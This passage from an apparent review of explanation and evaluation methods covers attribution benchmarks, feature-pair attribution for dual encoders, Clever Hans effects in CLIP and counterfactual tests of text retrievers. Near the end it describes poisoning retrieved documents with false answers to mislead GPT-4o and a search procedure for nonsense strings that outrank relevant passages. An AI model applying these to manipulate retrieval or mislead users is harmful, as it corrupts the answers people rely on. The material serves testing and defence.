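| LIME | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.367 |
| Feature ablation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.000 |

Integrated Gradients was exact for AND and OR but almost useless for the language model, possibly because the points on its path between two words don't correspond to real text. The test favored feature ablation, which scored perfectly, because deleting the trigger word stops the fixed response. No method averaged more than 8% on another version of the language model, which responded to the trigger less reliably.

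Kernel SHAP did much worse than Shapley value sampling, although both estimate the same quantity. A shortage of samples is a more likely cause than Kernel SHAP's linear fit, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. With enough samples, that fit returns the exact Shapley values even for a non-linear model.

The benchmark also revealed a fault in a popular software library, whose default version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on one hand-built network. The error fell to 0 when the researchers followed the recommendations in the original DeepLIFT paper.

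Results from trained networks are harder to interpret. On images where the background gave no clue to the right answer, about 95% of the attribution fell on the object for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer's remaining 30% could be an error in the attributions, or the transformer may have used the background. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it trains networks on artificial data but takes the correct scores from the formula that generated the data.

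Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by measuring the trained model's behaviour. They remove one part, such as the wings, from an artificial picture of a bird and use the change in the model's output as that part's correct score. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the model has seen. They also adapt the method to silhouettes, time series and tables, and report significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. However, this is only one of several ways to define the correct score. Under OR at (1,1), removing either input leaves the output unchanged, so both correct scores would be 0 and Shapley values of 0.5 would count as errors.

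*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP attributions for a model's internal features, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, on 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one about 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time when it removed something. Chance would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar gap between the presence and absence of a watermark. The known answer was imperfect here too, since the output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals.

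Benchmarks also need cases with nothing to find. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) adds interactions of known size to real answers to test methods for auditing language models. It also builds datasets with no added interactions, where every interaction a method reports is a false alarm.

### Features that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the tester knows which feature to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the user doesn't suspect (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. In some of the training sets, every image of one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

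To check that a model used the planted feature, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and measured the share that moved to the class associated with the feature. They called a model spurious if this share was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. The equivalent test for the CV models is to add the keyword to rejected CVs that lack it. The share accepted would then be 1 for "B only" and "A OR B", and 0 for "A only". For "A AND B", it would be the proportion of those applicants who have experience.

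The researchers then compared heat maps using a similarity score, where 1 means identical, values above 0.75 are high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. The results here are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the correct map for a spurious model highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: spurious model and correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
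| Tagged image: normal model and that same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: spurious model and normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but tended to highlight it even when the model did not. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both cases, which fits the earlier finding that its maps barely depend on the model. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

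A heat map can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown feature in such images. Three of the four scores in the last row are weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ between the two models. But an engineer would need a normal model to notice the difference, and the difference still wouldn't identify the tag as the cause. In contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

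Such differences help only if people notice and understand them. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about spurious features, the median rating for a model that relied on such features was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user names, rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

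### Audits that rely on attributions alone

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before an audit. The auditor trains a similar model that must use a known feature and checks that the planned method finds it. If the method fails, the auditor shouldn't rely on it to find that kind of feature. A method that passes may still miss features that nobody thought to test.

Developers can also build models whose attributions hide the features the models use, so a feature's absence from the attributions doesn't prove that the model ignores it. Even when the developer is honest, the impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee. Auditors can use attributions to decide which features to investigate, but they also need access to the model to test those features directly, along with any suspicious features the attributions leave out.

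## Tracing a similarity score to parts of both inputs

The attribution methods described so far explain a model that takes one input. A matching system takes two, and a word in a CV may raise the match score only because of a particular word in the job advert. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a similarity model multiplies the two embeddings, so its score depends on combinations of features from both inputs. *Feature-pair attribution* therefore scores each pair of parts, one from each input.

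### A table of pairs

Suppose a small dual encoder uses the same rule for CVs and adverts. It starts with the embedding (0, 0), adds (1, 0) if the text mentions the relevant experience, and adds (1, 2) if it contains the job title. If a CV and an advert each have both features, each has the embedding (2, 2), and their similarity score is the dot product, 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8.

Each embedding is a sum of two parts, so the dot product is a sum of four terms, one for each pair of parts from the CV and the advert. For example, the two titles together contribute (1, 2) · (1, 2) = 5.

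| | Experience in advert | Title in advert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in CV | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Title in CV | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 |

More than half of the score comes from the same title appearing in both texts. An attribution for the CV alone, with the advert held fixed, would give only the row totals, 2 and 6. A second encoder that adds (√2, 0) for experience and (0, √6) for the title has the same totals, but the four entries in its table of pairs are 2, 0, 0 and 6. If an applicant has the title but not the experience, and an advert asks for the experience without naming the title, the first encoder gives the match 1 point and the second gives it 0. This difference is visible in the tables of pairs but not in the row totals.

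A tester can also measure a pair's contribution by deletion. Let f be the match score, a the CV and b the advert, and let a′ and b′ be the same texts without the job title. Then

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) = 8 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 5

For any encoder e whose match score is a dot product, the left side equals [e(a) − e(a′)] · [e(b) − e(b′)]. The tester therefore only needs to embed each text once in full and once with each word missing, and can calculate the value for every pair of words from those embeddings. A 300-word CV and a 100-word advert together require 402 runs of the encoder.

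If the encoder is not linear, these contributions may not add up to the score. Deletion also misses words that can replace each other, as under the OR rule. Two other methods produce tables whose entries add up to the score or come close.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to dual encoders that use the same network for both inputs. A single output has one slope per input feature, but an embedding has many entries, so its slopes form a table, called a Jacobian, with one row for each embedding entry and one column for each input feature. Averaging this table along the line from the baseline to the input gives the *integrated Jacobian*, J. The contribution of feature i of input a and feature j of input b is

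Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × [Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ] × (bⱼ − rⱼ)

where r is the reference input (the baseline) and k runs over the entries of the embedding. In the small CV example the slopes are constant, so with an empty text as the reference, the formula gives the table above.

In general, the contributions add up to f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r) + f(r, r). This is the deletion formula with everything removed instead of one word. To make the last three terms zero, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding. Their reference is a row of padding tokens (blank fillers) as long as the input. They also replace cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity divides each embedding by its length and the reference's embedding now has length zero.

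Both changes alter the scores, so the model needs further training. Möller and colleagues call the loss of performance modest. On a benchmark of human similarity ratings, their best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. But those figures are for cosine similarity. The exact attributions explain the dot product, for which the adjusted model's correlation was 0.826. The attributions also describe the adjusted model, which may behave differently from the one a company already uses.

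The difference between the table's sum and the score measures the error from averaging over a limited number of points. For the best model, 50 points gave an average error of 0.005 when the method traced the score back to the network's ninth layer. Tracing it to the seventh layer took 1,000 points to reach an error of 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to converge at 2,500 points. Another model reached an error of about 0.01 for the input words themselves. Deeper layers need fewer points, but at those layers the network has already mixed each word's representation with those of other words, so an entry labelled "coffee" may partly reflect the words around it.

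A small error shows only that the attributions add up to the right total. The two CV encoders have different tables that both add up to 8, so Möller and colleagues overstate their result when they call the attributions provably correct because they sum to the score. Each row total is also the Integrated Gradients attribution for that feature with the other input held fixed, so the impossibility theorem can apply to it. The method separates interactions between the two texts but not interactions within one of them. If the encoder combined experience and the title by AND or by OR, the method would split the credit equally in both cases.

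Showing only the strongest pairs is risky too. In 1,000 test examples, the largest 5% of the contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. It fell below 5 points only when at least 78% of the pairs were included. Many contributions, such as those of the word "poorly" in one example, were negative and offset the positive ones.

### Using the method on an unmodified model

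Without the adjustment, part of the score may remain unexplained. Suppose the small CV encoder also added (1, 1) to every embedding. The full CV and advert would then each have the embedding (3, 3) and score 18 together, but the table would still add up to 8. The three reference terms account for the missing 10 points, and calculating them takes almost no extra work. According to Opitz and colleagues, attributions that ignore these terms correlate well enough with the exact ones.

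*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applied this approximate version to four CLIP-type models, which are dual encoders for pictures and captions. Each contribution paired a word with a patch of a picture. In an earlier experiment, people who heard "the boy will eat" tended to look at a cake before the speaker mentioned it. The attributions showed a similar preference.

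That agreement with people makes the attributions plausible, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful. The researchers also set negative contributions to zero because they considered them unreliable. This suited their purpose, but someone checking a match score would lose the evidence of mismatches, and the table would no longer add up to the score.

### BiLRP

BiLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network as shares of "relevance", to each entry of the two embeddings. Its developers first used it on images. The procedure has three steps:

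1. For each embedding entry k, run LRP from that entry back to the parts of the first input. Do the same for the second input.
2. For each pair of parts, multiply their relevances for entry k.
3. Add up the products over all the entries.

As a formula, the contribution of parts i and j is

Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ(i) × R′ₖ(j)

In the small CV example, experience and title each have a relevance of 1 for the first embedding entry, so all four pairs score 1. For the second entry, title has a relevance of 2 and experience has 0, so the pair of titles scores 4 and the other pairs score 0. Adding the scores for both entries gives 5 for the pair of titles and 1 for each of the other three pairs, as before.

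*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapts the method to transformers, the networks behind most current text encoders. Its rules treat the attention weights as constants, so the table leaves out any effect a word has by changing how much attention the network gives to other words. The rules also assign no relevance to constant terms inside the network, so the table may not add up exactly to the score.

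One test of BiLRP used a model trained to count the nouns that two sentences share. For this task, the correct table of word-pair scores contains only pairs of identical nouns. The average cosine similarity to this table was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a simple comparison of word embeddings and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives. The model's counts weren't perfect, so some of the remaining difference may come from errors in the model rather than in the explanation. A second test added words back to a sentence in order of relevance, and BiLRP again did best. But that test first summed each word's scores over all the words in the other sentence, so it didn't check whether the pairs were right.

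The BiLRP results also suggest that some models match texts in crude ways. BERT is a language model without special training on similarity. When the researchers averaged its word embeddings, the strongest positive contribution across 1,379 sentence pairs came from matching the markers that separate or end sentences. Every sentence has such a marker, regardless of the sentence's meaning. This contribution was much smaller in a model trained on similarity. On biomedical texts, both models relied mainly on identical or closely related words, such as "cancer" and "cancers". They were also less accurate on pairs with low true similarity, where shared vocabulary can mislead.

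### Cost and assumptions

| | Deleting pairs | Integrated Jacobians | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | One forward run per deleted word, plus one per full text | One backward pass per embedding entry, per text, per point on the line | One backward pass per embedding entry, per text |
| Do the pairs add up to the score? | Not in general | Yes, for an adjusted model with enough points | Approximately |
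| What the tester must choose | What replaces the deleted words | A reference input and a layer | Propagation rules for each kind of layer |

For an embedding with 768 entries, BiLRP needs 1,536 backward passes for a pair of texts. Vasileiou and Eberle report that this took about two minutes on a graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. Integrated Jacobians with 50 points need 76,800 passes, although the processor can run many at once. Memory can also be a problem, because one Jacobian contains about 59 million numbers if a text has 100 words and the network represents each with 768 numbers. A tester can store the results for a text and reuse them when comparing it with another, since both methods combine the two texts only in the final multiplication.

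Some systems compare pairs of words as part of their normal operation. ColBERT, a search model, finds the best match in a document for each word of the query and adds up those similarities. This gives a table of word-pair similarities with little extra computation. But Opitz and colleagues warn that ColBERT's word embeddings already include context, so a match between two positions may not be a match between the words themselves. They don't consider any of these methods guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each as separate evidence.

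### X-rays with printed text

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to examine image encoders that many developers reuse. One was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They scored the similarity of two chest X-rays as the dot product of their embeddings. When both X-rays came from patients with COVID-19, the similarity came from text-like markings on the two images. The high scores were correct, since both patients had the disease, but the markings were not signs of it.

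The team then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19, using two collections of X-rays. One came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and dated from 1992 to 2015, so all its images were negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, drew on many sources and had 342 positive and 193 negative images. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images.

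| Test images | Positive | Negative | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 0 | 45 | 100% (negatives only) | 0% |

The 40% figure represents 10 of 25 images, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 23% to 59%. Still, the classifier made no mistakes on the 45 NIH images, and the overall accuracy did not show this difference.

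LRP maps of the classifier showed that markings on the positive images counted as evidence for COVID-19, while markings in the upper right corner of the NIH images counted against it. The GitHub negatives had different markings from the NIH negatives, which suggests why the classifier often mistook them for positives.

This explanation fits the errors, but the researchers did not rerun the same X-rays with the markings covered. All the positive training images came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the NIH, so the classifier could have used any other difference between the collections, such as contrast. The researchers also did not test a second encoder, so we cannot tell how much of the problem came from PubMedCLIP and how much from the way they combined the data.

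*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to the original CLIP model. If that is right, other systems built on CLIP may have the same problem.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined CLIP itself and two other image encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while it traced the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores to the trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, all three encoders relied on the people and largely ignored the fish, with CLIP concentrating on faces.

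The researchers then trained classifiers on each encoder's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They included an ordinary supervised network for comparison. They tested the truck classifiers on 400 pictures, then added a similar logo to every picture and tested again. To test the fish classifiers, they selected the pictures that contained people and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the kind of fish.

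| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck test confirms what the BiLRP maps suggested. Adding the logo changed one feature of the same pictures, and only the CLIP classifier lost much accuracy. It made 78 mistakes with the logo added, and in 43 of them it identified another vehicle as a garbage truck, as expected. For the other classifiers, fewer than 15% of the mistakes were of this kind. If the logo had only hidden part of the picture or made it look strange, there would be no reason for the errors to favour garbage trucks.

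The fish test is weaker because it compares different pictures, and those with people may be harder for other reasons. Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise the lower accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins on pictures with people, but only Barlow Twins was clearly less accurate on these than on pictures without people. SimCLR did equally badly on both, and CLIP did slightly worse on pictures without people.

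The pattern of errors gives some further support. When the SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers mislabeled a picture with people, over 70% of the time they chose one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people. The network trained with labels did so in 55.4% of its mistakes on such pictures. Editing the people out of the same pictures would be a more direct test.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed text or a face often helps to identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. These explanations are reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate the training method, because CLIP learned from captioned internet pictures and the supervised network learned from ImageNet,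 a standard collection of labelled photographs.

### Removing CLIP's response to text

The researchers then tried to repair CLIP. An early layer of its image encoder contains many *feature maps*, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. They removed the maps that responded most strongly to text and repeated the truck test.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original trucks (%) | Accuracy with logo added (%) |
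|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the logo's effect without lowering accuracy on the original pictures, which is further evidence that the logo affected the classifier through those maps. With 20 maps removed, the logo made no difference to accuracy, but the classifier did worse on pictures both with and without it, so the encoder had probably also lost information about the trucks. Anyone making such a repair therefore has to check accuracy on both sets of pictures.

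Changing the encoder could benefit every system built on it, so developers would not have to correct each classifier separately. It could also harm systems that need to read text in pictures, such as one that recognises road signs, and the truck test doesn't measure that harm. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report trying the repair on PubMedCLIP, so it is unknown whether it would reduce the false positives on the GitHub X-rays.

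## What text retrieval models respond to besides relevance

Developers usually check whether a search system ranks relevant documents above irrelevant ones by running it on a retrieval benchmark. A benchmark has a set of queries, a large collection of documents, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Two common measures are Recall@10, the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top ten results, and nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

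A retriever can do well on such a benchmark without recognising answers. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the relevant passage names both the game and its publisher, while almost every other document in the collection names neither. A retriever that only looks for the name of the game will therefore put the right passage near the top. The company's past CVs had the same problem, because experience and the keyword always occurred together. To tell whether a retriever recognises answers or only matches names, a tester needs documents that contain the name but not the answer.

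In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested Contriever, a retriever trained on unlabelled text. On 7,170 factual questions, it had an nDCG@10 of 0.50, and a version trained further on real search queries did only slightly better, at 0.52. But given two documents that both opened with a sentence about the right subject, Contriever tended to score the one whose opening sentence lacked the answer above the one whose opening sentence contained it.

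Word-based methods can also compete with the best embeddings. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven benchmarks. SPLADE-v3, which represents each text as a list of weighted words, rivalled the best dense retriever and had the top score on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions. SPLADE-v3 adds related words to its lists, so it does more than literal matching, but its results suggest that a model can score well on these benchmarks without representing the meaning of a whole passage as one embedding.

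### Three ways to build a pair of documents

For retrieval, a counterfactual pair consists of one query and two documents. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, built on earlier diagnostic tests and described three ways to make such pairs:

- *Measure and match*: find two existing documents that are equal on one measurement, such as length, and differ on another, such as how often they contain the query's words. The texts are real, but a program has to be able to measure the property.
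- *Textual manipulation*: edit a document, for instance by shuffling its words, and compare it with the original. This works for any document, but the edited text may not resemble anything people write.
- *Dataset transfer*: use pairs of texts that people made for another purpose, such as news articles and their summaries. The texts are authentic, but the tester may have to invent a query.

A pair counts as +1 if the model scores the first document higher by more than a threshold δ, −1 if it scores the second higher by more than δ, and 0 otherwise. The test result is the average of these values. MacAvaney and colleagues set δ for each model to the median score gap between neighbouring results in its top ten, so that differences too small to change many rankings count as 0.

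The table gives some of their results for textual manipulation. Positive numbers mean that the model scored the changed document higher than the original. BM25 is a classic formula based on how often the query's words occur in a document, how rare those words are, and how long the document is. The BERT and T5 models are neural networks that take the query and the document together as input.

| Change to the document | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
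|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Whole text replaced with the query | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |

The neural models used more than word counts. Shuffling the words lowered their scores, and when two documents contained the query's words equally often, they tended to score the more relevant one higher (+0.34 for BERT and +0.41 for T5, compared with −0.03 for BM25). But adding an irrelevant sentence often raised their scores, and BERT almost always scored a copy of the query above a real passage, even a relevant one. This can be desirable when someone types the name of a page they want to find, as MacAvaney and colleagues note, but it is a fault when the person wants an answer.

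When the researchers replaced relevant passages with the query, another model, EPIC, preferred the query in 1,321 of the 2,501 pairs and the passage in 1,129. These opposite preferences mostly cancelled out, so its average was only +0.08.

### Pairs made from labelled facts

Fayyaz and colleagues applied dataset transfer to dense retrievers. They took Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles normally used to train and test programs that extract relations from text. Annotators have labelled facts in the articles as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns each triple into a question, here "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the triple's last item is the answer.

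The researchers chose facts for which only one sentence in the article, which they called the evidence sentence, contained both the subject and the answer. They sorted the other sentences into those that mention the subject without the answer and those that mention neither, then built documents from the three kinds. The sorting depends on complete labels, since otherwise a sentence that seems to lack the answer might contain it. Re-DocRED adds many facts that the annotators of an earlier version missed.

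To decide which properties to test, they examined 60 retrieval errors with a feature-pair attribution method. They linked 33 of the errors to long documents, 19 to a missing answer, 11 to a preference for literal matches, 6 to repetition and 2 to position, with some errors linked to more than one of these. They then used the pairs to run the tests, with 250 queries in each.

| Property | First document | Second document |
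|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with a sentence that names the subject but lacks the answer |
| Length | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence followed by the rest of the document |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two others that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two others that do not |
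| Literal match | Uses the same form of the name as the query | Uses another form of the name |

In the last four tests, the retrievers preferred documents that were shorter, put the evidence first, repeated the subject or matched the query's wording. Both documents in each test contained the answer, so a retriever that responded only to the answer would have scored them about equally. Repetition had the weakest effect. When only one document contained the answer, most retrievers preferred it, and the two Dragon models did so most clearly.

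The test of literal matching uses both the short and the long form of each name. Dragon+ scored documents higher when they used the same form as the query, whether that was the short form (t = 16.62 in a paired t-test) or the long form (t = 21.04). A general bias toward short names could explain the first result but not the second.

These t values are far above the 1.97 needed for significance, but they measure how consistent a difference is, not how many places a document would move in a ranking. With 250 pairs, a t of 16.62 means the average difference was about 1.05 standard deviations. Fayyaz and colleagues compare the t values for length and position with those for the answer, but this comparison doesn't show which property affects rankings more. A threshold like δ would help with this.

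Some pairs also differ in more than one property. In the published example for repetition, the query is about where James Paul Maher was born. The evidence sentence uses only "Maher", but one of the sentences added to the first document includes his full name, so that document has a literal match with the query as well as more mentions. The length and position tests isolate a single property better because they reuse the same evidence sentence and only add or move text.

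Newer work suggests that the position effect is widespread. *PosIR* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the position of the relevant text from document length, which earlier studies often varied together. It reports that embedding models show a position bias across many languages and that the bias grows as documents get longer.

Length has less consistent effects. In the experiments by MacAvaney and colleagues, length alone made little difference to most models, and adding an irrelevant sentence often raised a document's score. The dense retrievers in the later study gave longer documents lower scores. The two studies used different kinds of model and different pairs, so a tester shouldn't assume that either result holds for another system.

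### One pair in full

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these properties in one test. For the query about the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity, they built two documents:

- The *foil* gives the name of the game twice and then a sentence saying that it "received mixed reviews upon its release". It doesn't mention the publisher.
- The *evidence document* opens with four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria. Next comes a sentence saying that the game was "developed by Ubisoft Montreal and published by Ubisoft". The same four sentences about Isa follow.

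The foil is shorter, repeats the name and starts with it. Only the evidence document answers the question.

A small calculation shows how a retriever could choose the foil. Suppose it represents each piece of text with two numbers, one for the game and one for the publisher, and averages each number over the document. The query is (1, 1), and a document's score is the dot product of its averages with the query.

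1. The foil has three pieces, each (1, 0). Their average is (1, 0), so the foil scores 1.
2. The evidence document has eight sentences with (0, 0) and one with (1, 1). Their average is (1/9, 1/9), so this document scores 2/9, or about 0.22.
3. On its own, the evidence sentence would score 2. Adding just two unrelated sentences lowers this to 0.67, which is already below the foil.

This imaginary retriever gives the publisher as much weight as the game. It would also pass the answer test, because with four unrelated sentences after each opening, the document with the answer scores 0.4 and the one without it scores 0.2. It fails the combined test only because the unrelated text dilutes the evidence. Failing the combined test therefore shows only that other properties can outweigh an answer, not that the retriever ignores answers.

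The real retrievers rarely preferred the evidence document. Dragon+ did so in 3 of 250 pairs (1.2%), and the best model, ReasonIR-8B, did so in 20 (8%). Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that compressing a document into one embedding causes much of the preference for short texts. Compression can't fully explain the combined result, because ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each word or word piece and still preferred the evidence document in only 7.6% of pairs.

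Few real documents look like either member of these pairs, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary searches. Dragon+ had a Recall@10 of 0.63 on the larger set of questions from the same dataset. The test matters more where people can write text to make a retriever rank it highly, as an applicant might by repeating a job title at the top of a CV.

### The effect on a language model's answers

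Many systems pass the retrieved text to a language model, which writes an answer. To estimate the possible damage, Fayyaz and colleagues gave different documents directly to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the evidence document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini answered 88.0%. With the foil, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

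The researchers also made a "poisoned" version of the foil by adding a false answer, for example that Electronic Arts published the game. Five of the six retrievers tested ranked it above the evidence document in every pair, and the sixth, Contriever, did so in 98.8% of them. The paper reports that giving language models the poisoned document lowered their performance by 34% compared with giving them no document. Each model received only one document at a time. A system that retrieves ten might also find the correct answer, and the experiment didn't test which answer the language model would then use.

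### Strings without meaning

All of these pairs use readable text. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, asked whether a string with no meaning could score higher than a relevant passage. For each query, the method works as follows:

1. Start with 256 characters of filler, made of colons and spaces.
2. Replace one character, chosen at random, with another random visible character.
3. Reject the new string if it contains any word of three or more letters from the query.
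4. Keep the change only if it raises the cosine similarity between the string and the query.
5. Repeat for 50,000 attempts, then add the final string to the document collection and rank it.

The search uses only the retriever's scores, so it needs no access to the model's weights. Gupta ran it on five dense retrievers and seven datasets, with 256 queries for each combination, and compared each string with the relevant passage that the retriever scored highest.

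On average, the strings outscored the best relevant passage in 32 of the 35 combinations. The three exceptions all involved ArguAna, a dataset of arguments. In 28 combinations, the median string ranked first in the whole collection. The success rate for individual queries varied much more. On ArguAna, it ranged from 19.1% for the retriever BGE-M3 to 99.2% for E5.

Controls on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, show how much the search contributed. The table gives the share of queries for which each kind of string scored higher than the best relevant passage.

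| String | E5 | BGE-base | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 98.4% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Random characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random edits with the same edit budget | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Query words repeated | 96.9% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Optimised, without letters | 44.1% | 37.9% | 56.6% |

Random strings almost never won, so the retrievers don't simply favour strange text. Repeating the query's words worked about as well as 50,000 optimisation attempts, which fits the earlier results on repetition and literal matching.

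The ban on query words covers only whole words, so a string for a query about vegetarians could still contain "veg", and such fragments might carry some meaning for the model. In the row without letters, which excludes these fragments, the success rate was more than a third lower for every retriever, so letters clearly helped. But strings of digits and symbols still succeeded for 38–57% of queries, which word fragments can't explain. Gupta leaves open which parts of the strings produce the high scores.

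The controls also show that a similarity score means little on its own. Random strings had an average cosine similarity of 0.742 with the query under E5, compared with 0.838 for the best relevant passages. Under Contriever, the figures were 0.263 and 0.540. A cutoff of 0.7 for a good match would accept many random strings under E5 and reject many relevant passages under Contriever.

### What an optimised input shows

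These strings prove that a high score from the tested retrievers doesn't guarantee a meaningful match. They don't show how often an ordinary search goes wrong. The method looks for the retriever's worst errors, which people writing ordinary documents aren't trying to cause, and the random controls suggest that such strings are very unlikely to arise by chance. The strings also don't identify a feature that the retriever relies on in normal text. A pair of readable texts that differ in one property is more useful for that.

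The strings matter more if someone has a reason to search for them. For example, a job applicant who could submit a CV repeatedly and see its exact match score could try the same method, although it would take many attempts. On the three retrievers Gupta studied in more detail, 20.5% of the strings beat the best passage after 1,000 attempts and 72.9% did after 10,000. The strings are also easy to recognise as nonsense, so a simple filter could catch them.

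Strings optimised for one retriever usually failed on others. On SciFact, strings made for E5 succeeded for 98.4% of queries on E5, 8.6% on BGE-base and 5.1% on Contriever. NFCorpus, a medical dataset, was a partial exception, with success rates of 11–35% on other retrievers. An attacker would therefore usually need access to the target retriever's scores. The poor transfer also suggests that most of the effect is specific to each model.

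The strings were less effective against ColBERTv2, which gave relevant passages the higher average score on five of the seven datasets. The strings' success rate ranged from 2.3% to 60.9%. Gupta treats this as a finding about the models tested rather than about how they compare texts, since the models also differ in other ways. Another model, which reads the query and the document together, scored the relevant passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. Gupta doesn't report optimising strings against that model, so the strings may again have transferred poorly.

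### Negation

A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings, so they can test whether a retriever does more than match topics. NevIR, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, contains pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as one describing a locked box and one describing an unlocked box. Each document has its own query, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

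Random guessing would get both queries right for 25% of pairs. A model that ignores the negation does worse, because it ranks the same document higher for both queries and never gets both right. Most models in the original study scored around 25% or lower.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments with newer models and found some improvement. Language models that receive a list of documents and reorder it did best, with gains of about 20% over earlier approaches, but they still did worse than people. Some newer dual encoders, such as GritLM, had also improved.

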